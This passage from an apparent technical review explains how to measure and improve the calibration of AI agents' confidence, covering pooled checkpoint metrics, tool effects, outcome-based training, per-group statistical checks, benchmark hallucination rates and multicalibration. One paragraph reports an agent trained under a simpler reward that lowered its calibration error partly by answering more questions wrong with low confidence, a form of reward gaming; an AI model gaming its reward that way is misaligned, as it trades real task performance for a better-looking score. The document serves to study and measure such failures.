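The models' decisions closely followed their stated confidence. Each model behaved roughly as if it accepted only contracts for which its confidence was above a cutoff. The models were also risk-averse, so they required better than even odds to accept a bet that paid as much as it cost. A modest fall in confidence could therefore move many contracts below the cutoff. As a result, the models made better decisions even though their forecasts were still miscalibrated.

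The design has some limits. Barkan and colleagues switched off extended reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the problem privately before forecasting. Models didn't learn whether they would have succeeded on contracts they declined, so a model that had become too cautious would have received little evidence of it. All nine contracts involved similar Python problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether failing at one kind of task improves forecasts on another.

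### Pooling checkpoints hides late overconfidence

Lin and colleagues propose trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), which measures the calibration of forecasts made during a run. At chosen checkpoints, the evaluator records the agent's estimated probability that the run will succeed. When the run ends, the evaluator labels every estimate from that run with its outcome, success or failure. The evaluator then pools the checkpoints from all runs and calculates their ECE, counting each checkpoint as a separate case.

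Lin and colleagues point out that errors at different stages can cancel in this pool. For example, suppose an agent always reports a confidence of 0.7 over 100 runs. All 100 runs reach the first checkpoint, and 80 eventually succeed. Only 20 are still going at the second checkpoint, and four of those succeed. The pool contains 120 checkpoints, 84 of them from successful runs, so the success rate is 0.7 and TC-ECE is zero. But the agent is underconfident by 0.1 at the first checkpoint and overconfident by 0.5 at the second.

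Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, showed a similar pattern on 300 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. The model could search for articles and take up to six steps. Its TC-ECE over 954 checkpoints was 0.125. The confidence gap rose steadily from −0.166 at the first step to +0.320 at the sixth.

The model's confidence hardly changed between those two steps, even though easy questions had left the pool by the sixth. All 300 runs had a first step, and 66% of them succeeded, so the gap of −0.166 puts mean confidence at about 0.49. Only 15 runs reached the sixth step, and two of those succeeded, so the gap of +0.320 puts mean confidence at about 0.45.

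Recalibrating all the checkpoints together with isotonic regression reduced TC-ECE to 0.028. It shrank the early gaps but left the late ones almost unchanged. An evaluator who looked only at the pooled TC-ECE would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

An evaluator who splits the results by step may still miss the drift by looking only at the size of the errors. Lin and colleagues found that the largest ECE at any one step was 2.3 times the pooled ECE. But in simulations, a perfectly calibrated forecaster had a median ratio of 2.2, because small groups inflate ECE. Their comparison also left out the fifth and sixth steps, where the gaps were largest, because each had fewer than 30 checkpoints. The signed gap needs less data because it is a simple average with no bins, and it also shows the direction of the error.

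Gemini 3.1 Pro was less well calibrated than Qwen on the same questions, with a TC-ECE of 0.248, even though it succeeded in more of its runs (72% compared with 66%). It was overconfident by 0.245 in the early steps and by 0.608 in the late ones, although the late figure is based on only 13 checkpoints.

The 50-step ALFWorld runs provide more data on late steps. Over the first ten steps, Qwen3.5-9B was underconfident by 0.117 and Llama-3.1-8B was overconfident by 0.301. Over the last ten, Qwen was overconfident by 0.420 and Llama by 0.832. Yet at these late steps, both models were underconfident about their individual actions, Qwen by 0.311 and Llama by 0.133. An evaluator can't infer the calibration of one kind of forecast from the other, even within the same run.

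In ALFWorld, the step number predicted success better than the agent's stated confidence. Successful runs tended to finish early, while failed runs continued toward the step limit. A predictor that used only the step number had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen's runs, compared with 0.533 for Qwen's stated confidence. For Llama, the figures were 0.768 and 0.293. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means Llama tended to be more confident at steps in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded.

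After recalibration, Llama's forecasts had a TC-ECE below 0.001 and an AUROC of 0.498. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of scores, so its best fit was practically the same forecast for every step, equal to the average success rate of 11%.

The step number isn't always so informative. On HotpotQA, where Gemini's runs were short and similar in length, the step number had an AUROC of 0.495. Lin and colleagues recommend it as a baseline because a supervisor always knows how many steps an agent has taken. But a predictor that uses the total length of a run can look much better than it is, since nobody knows that length until the run is over.

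*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports similar overconfidence in a larger and more recent open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which searched the web for answers to the hard questions in BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. Halfway through its runs, the model's mean confidence was 77%, while its success rate was 31%. The ECE of 0.463 matched the gap between those figures, so almost all of the calibration error came from overconfidence. Confidence at the last step was better calibrated but still too high, and early confidence was a weak predictor of failure.

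A checkpoint halfway through a run is useful for research, but a live supervisor can't use it without knowing when the run will end. The quarter-way points in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment have the same problem. Checkpoints at fixed step numbers avoid this problem, but the set of runs being compared then differs at each step.

### Search tools and code tools

What an agent learns during a run depends on its tools. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared web search with a code interpreter, which runs programs and returns their output. They tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, in three conditions: without tools, with tools but no extra training, and with tools after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, had taught it to use them. For each set of questions, they measured the model's mean confidence on the questions it got wrong in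 all three conditions.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, no training | Tool, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 mathematics | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 mathematics | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because a faulty program often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something. A page that shares a few words with the question can look like evidence even if it doesn't contain the answer.

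The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the search questions were about facts and the code questions were about mathematics. Confidence on wrong answers is also only one part of overall calibration. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine, accuracy rose from 15.5% without tools to 43.1% after training. The model's total overconfidence therefore probably fell, even though it became more confident in its remaining wrong answers. The model also remained overconfident when it used code, with a mean confidence of 0.87 or more on wrong answers in mathematics.

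Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents with a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated confidence. A correct answer earns at least 1 point and a wrong one at most 0, and both earn more when the confidence is closer to the outcome. For Qwen2.5-3B, ECE fell from 0.528 to 0.303 on Natural Questions and from 0.610 to 0.192 on a set of factual questions not used in training. Accuracy rose slightly on both. The improvement carried over from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to a live search service.

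Keeping the rewards for right and wrong answers separate was important. Under a simpler reward, a wrong answer scored no lower than a correct one if both were given with zero confidence. ECE on Natural Questions fell to 0.091 under this reward, but accuracy dropped to 22.3%. The agent became better calibrated partly by getting more questions wrong and reporting low confidence in its answers to them.

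When the researchers used their preferred reward to train a mathematics agent with code, ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on the much harder AIME 2024 problems. All the models in these experiments had 3 to 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether larger ones respond to tools the same way.

### Predicting success from the record of a run

Another approach trains a separate predictor on records of the agent's runs, without changing the agent. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, calculate 48 features from the probabilities of the tokens that the agent wrote. The features describe the first and last steps, how much the probabilities vary within a step or change from one step to the next, and the length of the run. A logistic regression then converts a weighted sum of the features into an estimated probability of success.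 One version keeps only the most useful features, which reduces the risk of overfitting when there are only a few hundred runs.

This version was far better calibrated than the agent's stated confidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it reduced ECE from 0.454 to 0.102 and raised AUROC from 0.593 to 0.706. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, ECE fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. Most of the improvement on the exam therefore came from learning how rarely the agent succeeded, and the version became only slightly better at distinguishing runs that would succeed from those that would fail.

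Zhang and colleagues also tested the predictors on new kinds of questions without retraining them. The table compares each one with a predictor trained on the new questions.

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE, transferred | ECE, trained on test subject | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, trained on test subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
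| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

In the last row, the transferred predictor ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam as well as the predictor trained on them, but its probabilities were off by 50 percentage points on average. AUROC measures only ranking, so a developer who checked nothing else would have missed the calibration error.

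Similarity between tasks was also a poor guide to whether calibration would transfer. Runs on Humanity's Last Exam had features similar to those of runs on MMLU-Pro, but calibration did not transfer between them. It did transfer between MMLU-Pro and StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that need several facts, even though the two belong to different categories. Zhang and colleagues think the form of the answer may matter, because both MMLU-Pro and StrategyQA call for a short choice.

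Training on a wider range of tasks helped. On GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require planning and tools, a predictor trained on seven sets of questions had a lower ECE (0.118) than one trained on GAIA itself (0.142). The GAIA predictor was better by AUROC (0.686 against 0.647) and by Brier score (0.233 against 0.245). The general predictor's overall level of confidence was about right on new tasks, but it was worse at predicting which of them would succeed.

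The method needs token probabilities, which some commercial systems don't provide. In these experiments, it also used the complete record of each run, so it could help a user decide whether to trust a result but not whether to interrupt the run.

### Training confidence on the final outcome

Hathidara instead trained the agent to forecast the outcome at every step. The agent attempts each task several times during training. Once an attempt ends, every confidence score c from that attempt earns

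1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This is the Brier score turned into a reward, so the agent does best by reporting its true chance of success. A further term in the reward discourages it from using only the extremes of the scale.

In live ALFWorld runs, the method reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the reward used. Much of this reduction again came from learning the average. Before training, mean confidence was 0.475, although only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs. Afterward, mean confidence was between 0.082 and 0.163. Training that rewarded only the correct format left ECE at 0.429, so the improvement came from rewarding calibration. The agent's success rate stayed at about 20%.

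Discrimination also improved, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. These early steps are the fairest test because the step number gives almost no information there. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

High confidence could mean that the task is easy or that this attempt is going well. To separate the two, Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. AUROC on this comparison was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterward, with no significant improvement. The gain came from recognizing earlier which tasks the agent would fail. That helps a user decide which tasks to give to a person, but not when to abandon a bad attempt and start again.

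Results elsewhere were mixed. In TextWorld, a collection of text-based games, training did improve the comparison between attempts at the same task, by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps, but the advantage disappeared over the whole run. AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.729 with a 14-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld. Live tests in WebShop, a simulated online store, were inconclusive because the agent rarely succeeded.

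Hathidara retrained the agent for each of these settings, so the results show that the training method works in more than one environment, but not that an agent trained to forecast its success in household tasks would be calibrated when it first shopped online.

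## Checking calibration within groups named in advance

Measuring each group of cases separately exposes errors that cancel in an overall score. An evaluator can do this in four steps.

1. Choose the groups and write them down before seeing any outcomes. At least one grouping should separate familiar tasks from novel ones.
2. Collect outcomes for enough tasks in every group, and record the agent's confidence before anyone knows the outcome.
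3. For each group, report the number of tasks, the confidence gap with a 95% interval, a reliability diagram and the AUROC.
4. Report the worst group next to the average over all tasks.

### Choosing the groups and collecting outcomes

To group a coding agent's tasks by familiarity, an evaluator could count the tasks the agent has already attempted in each programming language and call a language novel if there are fewer than 20. Tasks could also be grouped by the tools they require or the length of the files. The written plan should also include the cutoffs, because an evaluator who tries several afterward can pick one that makes the agent look calibrated. The groups must not depend on the outcomes, since sorting tasks by success creates an apparent hard–easy effect even in a calibrated agent. Evaluators need additional methods to handle tasks that belong to several groups and to find groups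 the list may have missed in which the agent does badly.

A random sample of an agent's usual work may contain too few novel tasks. The evaluator can instead draw 200 tasks from each group and reweight the results to calculate the overall figures.

For the coding agent that gives every task a confidence of 0.8, the results would look like this.

| Group | Tasks | Successes | Confidence gap | 95% interval | AUROC |
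|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 750 | 675 | −0.10 | −0.12 to −0.08 | 0.50 |
| Novel | 250 | 125 | +0.30 | +0.24 to +0.36 | 0.50 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 0.00 | −0.02 to +0.02 | 0.50 |

The gap between average confidence and success rate isn't enough, because overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel within a group. A reliability diagram shows these errors if they occur at different confidence scores. AUROC computed within each group, unlike the overall AUROC, shows whether confidence helps to choose between tasks in that group. An agent that gave a confidence of 0.9 to every familiar task and 0.5 to every novel one would have an overall AUROC of 0.73, but 0.50 within each group.

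### How many tasks a group needs

Suppose an agent has a mean confidence of 0.90 on a group of 50 tasks and succeeds at 40 of them. The gap is 0.10, but a few lucky or unlucky outcomes could change it considerably. If the agent gives every task the same confidence, the standard error of the gap is

√(success rate × failure rate ÷ number of tasks).

For this group, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) = 0.057. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap of 0.10, from −0.01 to 0.21. It includes zero, so the agent might be calibrated. If the agent instead succeeds at 160 of 200 tasks, the gap is still 0.10, but the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.16 and excludes zero.

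The result for the smaller group is borderline. The Wilson interval, an alternative that is usually more accurate in small samples, runs from 0.01 to 0.23 and just excludes zero. An evaluator should choose the interval method in advance, along with the groups. With either method, 50 tasks are too few to tell whether the agent is nearly calibrated or overconfident by 20 points, so an interval that includes zero is not evidence of good calibration.

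To estimate the gap to within h on either side, an evaluator needs about

3.84 × success rate × failure rate ÷ h²

tasks. With a success rate of 80%, a margin of 0.05 takes about 250 tasks, and half that margin takes four times as many. With a success rate of 50%, a margin of 0.05 takes about 380.

If an agent attempts each of 50 tasks four times, the 200 outcomes usually contain less information than outcomes from 200 separate tasks would, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The evaluator can account for this with a bootstrap, drawing many random samples of tasks with replacement and measuring how much the calibration gap varies between samples. Each draw of a task should include all its attempts.

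### False alarms among many groups

A 95% interval misses the true gap about 5% of the time. An evaluator who checks 20 calibrated groups should therefore expect one of them to look miscalibrated. If the groups are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of groups and compares the result with each group's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the group were calibrated. With 20 groups, a p-value has to be below 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025 for the group to be flagged as miscalibrated. Holm's method is less strict but still keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 20, the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large.

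The group with 160 successes in 200 tasks has a p-value of about 0.0004, so its gap would be significant under either test. The correction requires a larger sample. At a success rate of 80%, an observed gap of 0.10 is significant with about 60 tasks if only one group is tested, but it needs about 150 to pass the Bonferroni threshold for 20 groups.

Picking out the worst group also tends to exaggerate its overconfidence. Suppose an agent is calibrated in all 20 groups, with 50 tasks in each and a success rate of 80%. Chance alone would make the worst group look overconfident by about 0.11 on average. An evaluator should therefore retest the worst group on new tasks before trusting the size of its gap.

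### Borrowing information from other groups

When groups are small, evaluators can improve the estimates by pulling each group's gap toward the average gap, an approach known as partial pooling:

pooled gap = w × group's gap + (1 − w) × average gap, where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + standard error²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps across groups. The evaluator estimates it from how much more the observed gaps vary than chance would explain. Suppose τ is 0.05 and the average gap is 0.02. For the group with 200 tasks, w is 0.76 and the gap moves from 0.10 to 0.08. For the group with 50 tasks, w is 0.44 and the gap moves further, from 0.10 to 0.055, because its data are less reliable.

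Partial pooling reduces the average error across groups, but it can hide a large gap in the group that matters most. Suppose a novel group has 20 tasks, ten of which succeed, and an observed gap of 0.30. The gap's standard error is 0.11, so w is 0.17 and the pooled gap is 0.07. If the other groups are all familiar, pooling treats most of the agent's error on novel tasks as chance. The evaluator should report the observed gap beside the pooled one, or pool novel groups only with one another.

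### Why ECE looks worse in small groups

ECE is a poor way to compare groups of different sizes because it tends to be too high when there are few cases. Kumar and colleagues analyzed this bias in 2019, as did Roelofs and colleagues in 2022. Even in a calibrated group, chance makes the success rate a little too high in some bins and too low in others. Signed gaps would average out to zero over many tests, but ECE uses absolute values, so gaps in either direction increase it.

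Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent attempts 50 tasks, ten at each of the confidence scores 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The success rate at each score typically misses the true chance by 0.07 to 0.12, and ECE averages about 0.10. With 5,000 tasks split the same way, ECE averages about 0.01. A report that gave ECE for 5,000 familiar tasks and 50 novel ones would make the agent look ten times worse on the novel tasks, even though it was calibrated on both.

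The signed gap doesn't have this bias, which is one reason to report it first. An evaluator who also wants ECE can use fewer bins in small groups, although wider bins allow more errors to cancel. The evaluator can also simulate a calibrated agent by randomly drawing success or failure for each task, with the probability of success equal to the confidence score, and then calculating ECE across all the tasks. Repeating this a thousand times shows whether the real ECE is higher than chance would produce.

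An evaluator who uses squared gaps can directly subtract the amount that chance adds, which is about r(1 − r) ÷ (n − 1) for a bin with n cases and a success rate of r.

### The Metacognitive Profile Atlas

In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) applied a group-by-group analysis to 33 language models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The questions, 250 in each of six subject areas, came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The models gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 for each question, and the prompt did not ask them to reason first.

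The Atlas reports AUROC figures, which measure discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, in each area. They don't measure calibration, so they don't show where models are overconfident.

| Subject area | Mean AUROC | Models for which it was the best area | Models for which it was the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
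| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

The top and bottom of this ordering were stable. When Cacioli resampled the questions 500 times, applied subjects such as law, medicine and accounting ranked first every time. Formal reasoning was in the bottom two in 93% of the samples and natural science in 92%. Accuracy doesn't explain the ordering in any simple way, since models were least accurate on the applied questions (83%) and most accurate in the humanities (92%).

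The middle of the ordering is much less certain. Of the 15 pairwise comparisons between areas, eight had p-values below 0.05, but only four remained significant after Holm's correction, all of them between applied subjects and another area. The difference between factual recall and natural science narrowly missed significance. Its p-value of 0.005 was the fifth smallest of the 15, so the threshold it had to meet was 0.05 ÷ 11, or about 0.0045.

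#### Profiles of individual models

The Atlas can't reliably show in which areas a particular model's confidence is informative. Cacioli split the questions into random halves and calculated each model's six AUROCs separately in both. If a model's profile were stable, the two sets of six would be similar, but the median correlation between them was only 0.16. The models' overall AUROCs were much more reproducible, with a correlation of 0.87 between halves.

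The main limitation is the small number of wrong answers. AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so even with 250 questions in an area, the estimate is unreliable if a model misses only a few. The median was 20 errors per model in each area, the minimum was two, and 28 of the 198 model-area combinations had fewer than ten. Only three errors underlie the humanities result for GLM-5, which seemed unusual because its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better in the humanities than in applied subjects.

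Gemini 2.5 Pro had the widest spread of the 33 models. Its AUROC was 0.889 in applied subjects and 0.485, about chance, in natural science, a difference that its overall AUROC of 0.712 doesn't show. The confidence intervals for the two areas don't overlap. But Cacioli singled out this model because its spread was the widest, so the true difference may be smaller. Its run also covered only 981 of the 1,500 questions.

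Subject areas are also a weak guide to results in individual subjects. Across models, the results for two subjects had an average correlation of 0.17, whether or not the subjects were in the same area. An evaluator who finds good discrimination in applied subjects overall can't assume that it holds for one of them, such as accounting.

#### A result that came from a parsing fault

The first version of the Atlas reported an unusual failure in GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Its confidence varied more than any other model's, yet its AUROC was only 0.530. Cacioli later withdrew this result because the software that read the responses had entered 50 whenever it couldn't find a confidence score, which happened for 980 of the model's 1,500 answers. On the 518 usable responses, the AUROC was 0.800.

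A short calculation shows how the default values could produce the original figure. Suppose 65% of answers get a default score regardless of whether they are right, and the real scores are all higher than the default and have an AUROC of 0.80. For a randomly chosen right answer and wrong answer:

- Both scores are real 12% of the time, and the right answer has the higher score in 80% of those pairs.
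- Both are defaults 42% of the time, which counts as one half for a tie.
- Only the right answer has a real score 23% of the time, so it always ranks higher.
- Only the wrong answer has a real score 23% of the time, so the right answer always ranks lower.

Together these give an AUROC of about 0.54, close to the 0.530 in the first version. The same fault would distort calibration. About 90% of the answers with a default score were correct, so the model would appear underconfident by 40 points on them.

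Removing the defaults doesn't fully repair the data. The share of missing scores ranged from 59% in natural science to 74% in factual recall, so the remaining questions aren't a random sample. Cacioli advises against interpreting this model's results by area and recommends that researchers report how often their software fills in a missing score. Excluding the model doesn't change the overall ordering of areas.

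#### What a higher AUROC can mean

Discrimination can improve for different reasons. From Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.771, mainly because the newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one got wrong with high confidence. On the 32 questions that only the newer model missed, its mean confidence was still 91%. From Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798, and confidence on the newer model's remaining errors fell from 89% to 81%. Both newer models score better on familiar exam questions, but Gemma 4 31B's confidence is of little use for detecting its new mistakes.

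The results also depend on how the evaluator asks for confidence. For 20 of the models, Cacioli had results from another test that asked whether to keep or withdraw each answer. AUROC on that test did not correlate with AUROC in the Atlas. A group-by-group report therefore applies only to the method used to measure confidence, and an agent that switches methods needs a new check.

### Subject differences in four small models

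Science also had poor results in a study with different models, questions and confidence scores. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) used signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer can tell two states apart from how readily the observer reports one of them. Here the states are a right and a wrong answer, and the confidence score comes from the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

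Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. This made 224,000 answers. Cacioli measured how informative confidence was by

information about correctness carried by confidence ÷ total uncertainty about correctness.

The result is 0 if confidence gives no information about whether an answer is right, and 1 if it fully determines whether the answer is right. This ratio measures discrimination, as AUROC does, and doesn't depend on calibration. It tends to be too high in small samples, as ECE does, because chance patterns look like information. To correct for this, Cacioli shuffled the confidence scores among the answers 2,000 times, which destroys any real relationship, and subtracted the average information that remained.

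The table shows the ratio for questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, at a temperature of 1.

| Subject | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Base | Gemma 2 9B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop culture | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.275 |
| Arts and literature | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.324 | 0.191 |
| Sports | 0.350 | 0.213 | 0.269 | 0.127 |
| History and politics | 0.244 | 0.192 | 0.297 | 0.143 |
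| Geography | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.284 | 0.084 |
| Science and technology | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.256 | 0.079 |

Confidence was least informative in science and technology for all four models, but the size of the difference varied. For Gemma, confidence was more than three times as informative in pop culture as in science, while for the Llama base model the two subjects were fairly close. This supports the Atlas's low ranking for natural science, but it isn't a direct replication because the subject categories differ and the models are much smaller.

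Abstention is more useful when a model's confidence is informative. When Cacioli kept only the most confident half of the answers, accuracy rose by 26 points for the Llama base model, from 48% to 74%. For Gemma, whose confidence was least informative overall, it rose by 17 points, from 63% to 80%.

Cacioli also withdrew a finding from this study. Earlier versions reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence, and on TriviaQA the two rankings were exact opposites. But the automatic scorer often rejected a correct answer if it appeared inside a longer sentence. It rejected 53% of the answers that human judges accepted from one model, and 26% from another. After Cacioli corrected the scoring, Mistral's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and its confidence went from the most informative of the four models to the third most informative. The inverse pattern weakened on TriviaQA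 and disappeared on a second set of questions.

This scoring fault would have made Mistral's measured confidence gap 13 points too high. The corrected scorer still makes mistakes. In a further check covering seven models, 18% of the answers it rejected were right. For a model with 40% of its answers rejected, that would make the gap about 7 points too high. If answers are longer in one group than another, the error could also look like a real difference in calibration between the groups.

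### AA-Omniscience and the choice to abstain

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, and it measures something people often confuse with calibration. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, humanities and social sciences, health, law, software engineering, and science, engineering and mathematics. The models have no search tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. Another language model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

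The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it ranges from −100 to 100 and abstaining costs nothing. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partly correct answers + abstentions).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% but the highest main score, 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers. Models from three companies led the six domains, so the best overall model wasn't the best in every subject.

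In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a revised version of the test, v1.1, for its general index of model ability. It cut the test to 3,000 questions by removing those that had become too easy or were already published. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results with a main score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. Since it did not get 21% of the questions right, its hallucination rate must be about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by a small model, LFM3-1.7B, at 8%.

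A color chart shows the results by domain, with scores scaled separately within each one. The best model in law is green and the worst is red, whatever their scores. This helps someone choose a model for legal questions, but it doesn't show whether models do worse in law than in health. It also doesn't show whether models are overconfident in either domain, because the underlying scores contain no probabilities.

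#### Why a hallucination rate is not a calibration error

Calibration measures how closely a model's stated probabilities match outcomes, while a hallucination rate depends on which questions the model answers.

| Model | Questions answered | Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Confidence gap on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 100 | 0.60 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 0.00 |
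| Cautious | 50 | 0.99 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 9% | +0.09 |

The bold model has the worst possible hallucination rate but is perfectly calibrated, so a user who reads its confidence knows to expect four mistakes in ten answers. The cautious model has a low hallucination rate but is overconfident by 9 points on the questions it answers, so a user expects almost no mistakes and gets one in ten answers.

The bold model makes the right choice under the benchmark's main score, because a wrong answer loses only as many points as a right one gains and the model has a better than 50% chance of being right. The two measures therefore reward different behavior, and neither shows whether a model's stated probabilities are accurate.

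To check calibration by domain, an evaluator would have to ask the model for a probability with every answer, then calculate the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy separately for law, health and the other domains. The model should also give its best answer and a probability on questions it would normally decline. Otherwise the gap covers only the questions it answered, which may be mostly familiar ones.

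Another Artificial Analysis benchmark does use probabilities. It tests decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each, and Artificial Analysis notes that this makes it possible to measure their calibration. The results page lists hallucination figures under accuracy and has a separate section for calibration. In the second version of this index, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a main score equal to

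50 × (1 + accuracy − Brier score).

On a document-processing test, the model Clef handled 36% of documents correctly and had a Brier score of 0.27. Celeris-1.1 Decision handled 24% correctly but had a better (lower) Brier score of 0.15, so both received the same overall score, 54.5. Artificial Analysis attributes the tie to Celeris's better calibration, but a Brier score also reflects discrimination and the difficulty of the task.

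Comparing each model with a constant forecast helps to separate these. If Clef had always given 0.36, its Brier score would have been 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.23, better than its actual 0.27, so Clef's probabilities must be miscalibrated. If Celeris had always given 0.24, its score would have been 0.18, worse than its actual 0.15, so its probabilities help to separate right decisions from wrong ones. Checking how well calibrated Celeris is, and whether that holds for both receipts and research papers, would require a reliability diagram for each type of document.

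## Calibrating across many overlapping groups at once

An evaluator can correct the scores in each group separately if no task belongs to more than one group. But a task may involve coding, require an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code) and come from a new customer, and each of these groups may need a different correction.

Suppose an agent does both coding and data analysis and gives all of its 1,000 tasks a confidence of 0.7.

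| Type of task | Tasks | Confidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, familiar library | 400 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Coding, unfamiliar library | 200 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Data analysis, unfamiliar library | 200 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Data analysis, familiar library | 200 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The agent succeeds at 700 tasks, so it is calibrated overall. The evaluator has named two groups, coding tasks and tasks with an unfamiliar library. The agent succeeds at 80% of the coding tasks, so their scores should rise to 0.8, and at 50% of the unfamiliar-library tasks, so their scores should fall to 0.5. But 200 tasks are in both groups, and the two corrections conflict for those tasks.

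Making the corrections one after the other doesn't work either. If the evaluator first raises the coding scores to a mean of 0.8, mean confidence on unfamiliar-library tasks becomes 0.75, and the evaluator must then lower those scores by 0.25. That corrects the unfamiliar-library group but reduces mean confidence on coding tasks to 0.72, which leaves an error of 0.08, close to the original 0.1.

The evaluator could instead correct every combination of groups separately. There are only four combinations here, but 20 overlapping groups can form more than a million, most of them with few tasks or none.

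Another option is to fit all the shifts together by regression, choosing the ones that minimize the Brier score. In this example, they are +0.2 for coding and −0.3 for an unfamiliar library, so a task in both groups gets −0.1. All four types of task then have the right score, but only because the two effects happen to be additive. In general, this method guarantees only that each group's mean confidence equals its success rate, so errors at different scores within a group can still cancel.

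### Multicalibration and its tolerance

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a stricter requirement, multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). For every group g in a chosen collection and every score v,

P(success | confidence = v, case in g) ≈ v.

They proved that scores meeting this requirement exist for any collection of large groups, and that the rule for calculating them only has to be slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

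To measure how far a group falls short, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, use the group average squared calibration error (gASCE):

gASCE(g) = Σ P(confidence = v | g) × (success rate in g at v − v)², summing over scores v.

In the example, it is 0.1² = 0.01 for coding tasks and 0.2² = 0.04 for tasks with an unfamiliar library. The scores are multicalibrated with tolerance α if, for every group,

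share of all cases in g × gASCE(g) ≤ α.

Weighting by share makes the rule looser for small groups. With α = 0.005, a group with 40% of the cases can have a gASCE of up to 0.0125, or a typical gap of 0.11 between confidence and success rate. A group with 2% of the cases can have a gASCE of up to 0.25, or a typical gap of 0.5. An agent that rarely meets novel tasks could therefore count as multicalibrated while being badly overconfident on them. To keep the typical gap in the small group to 0.1, the evaluator would have to set α to 0.0002.

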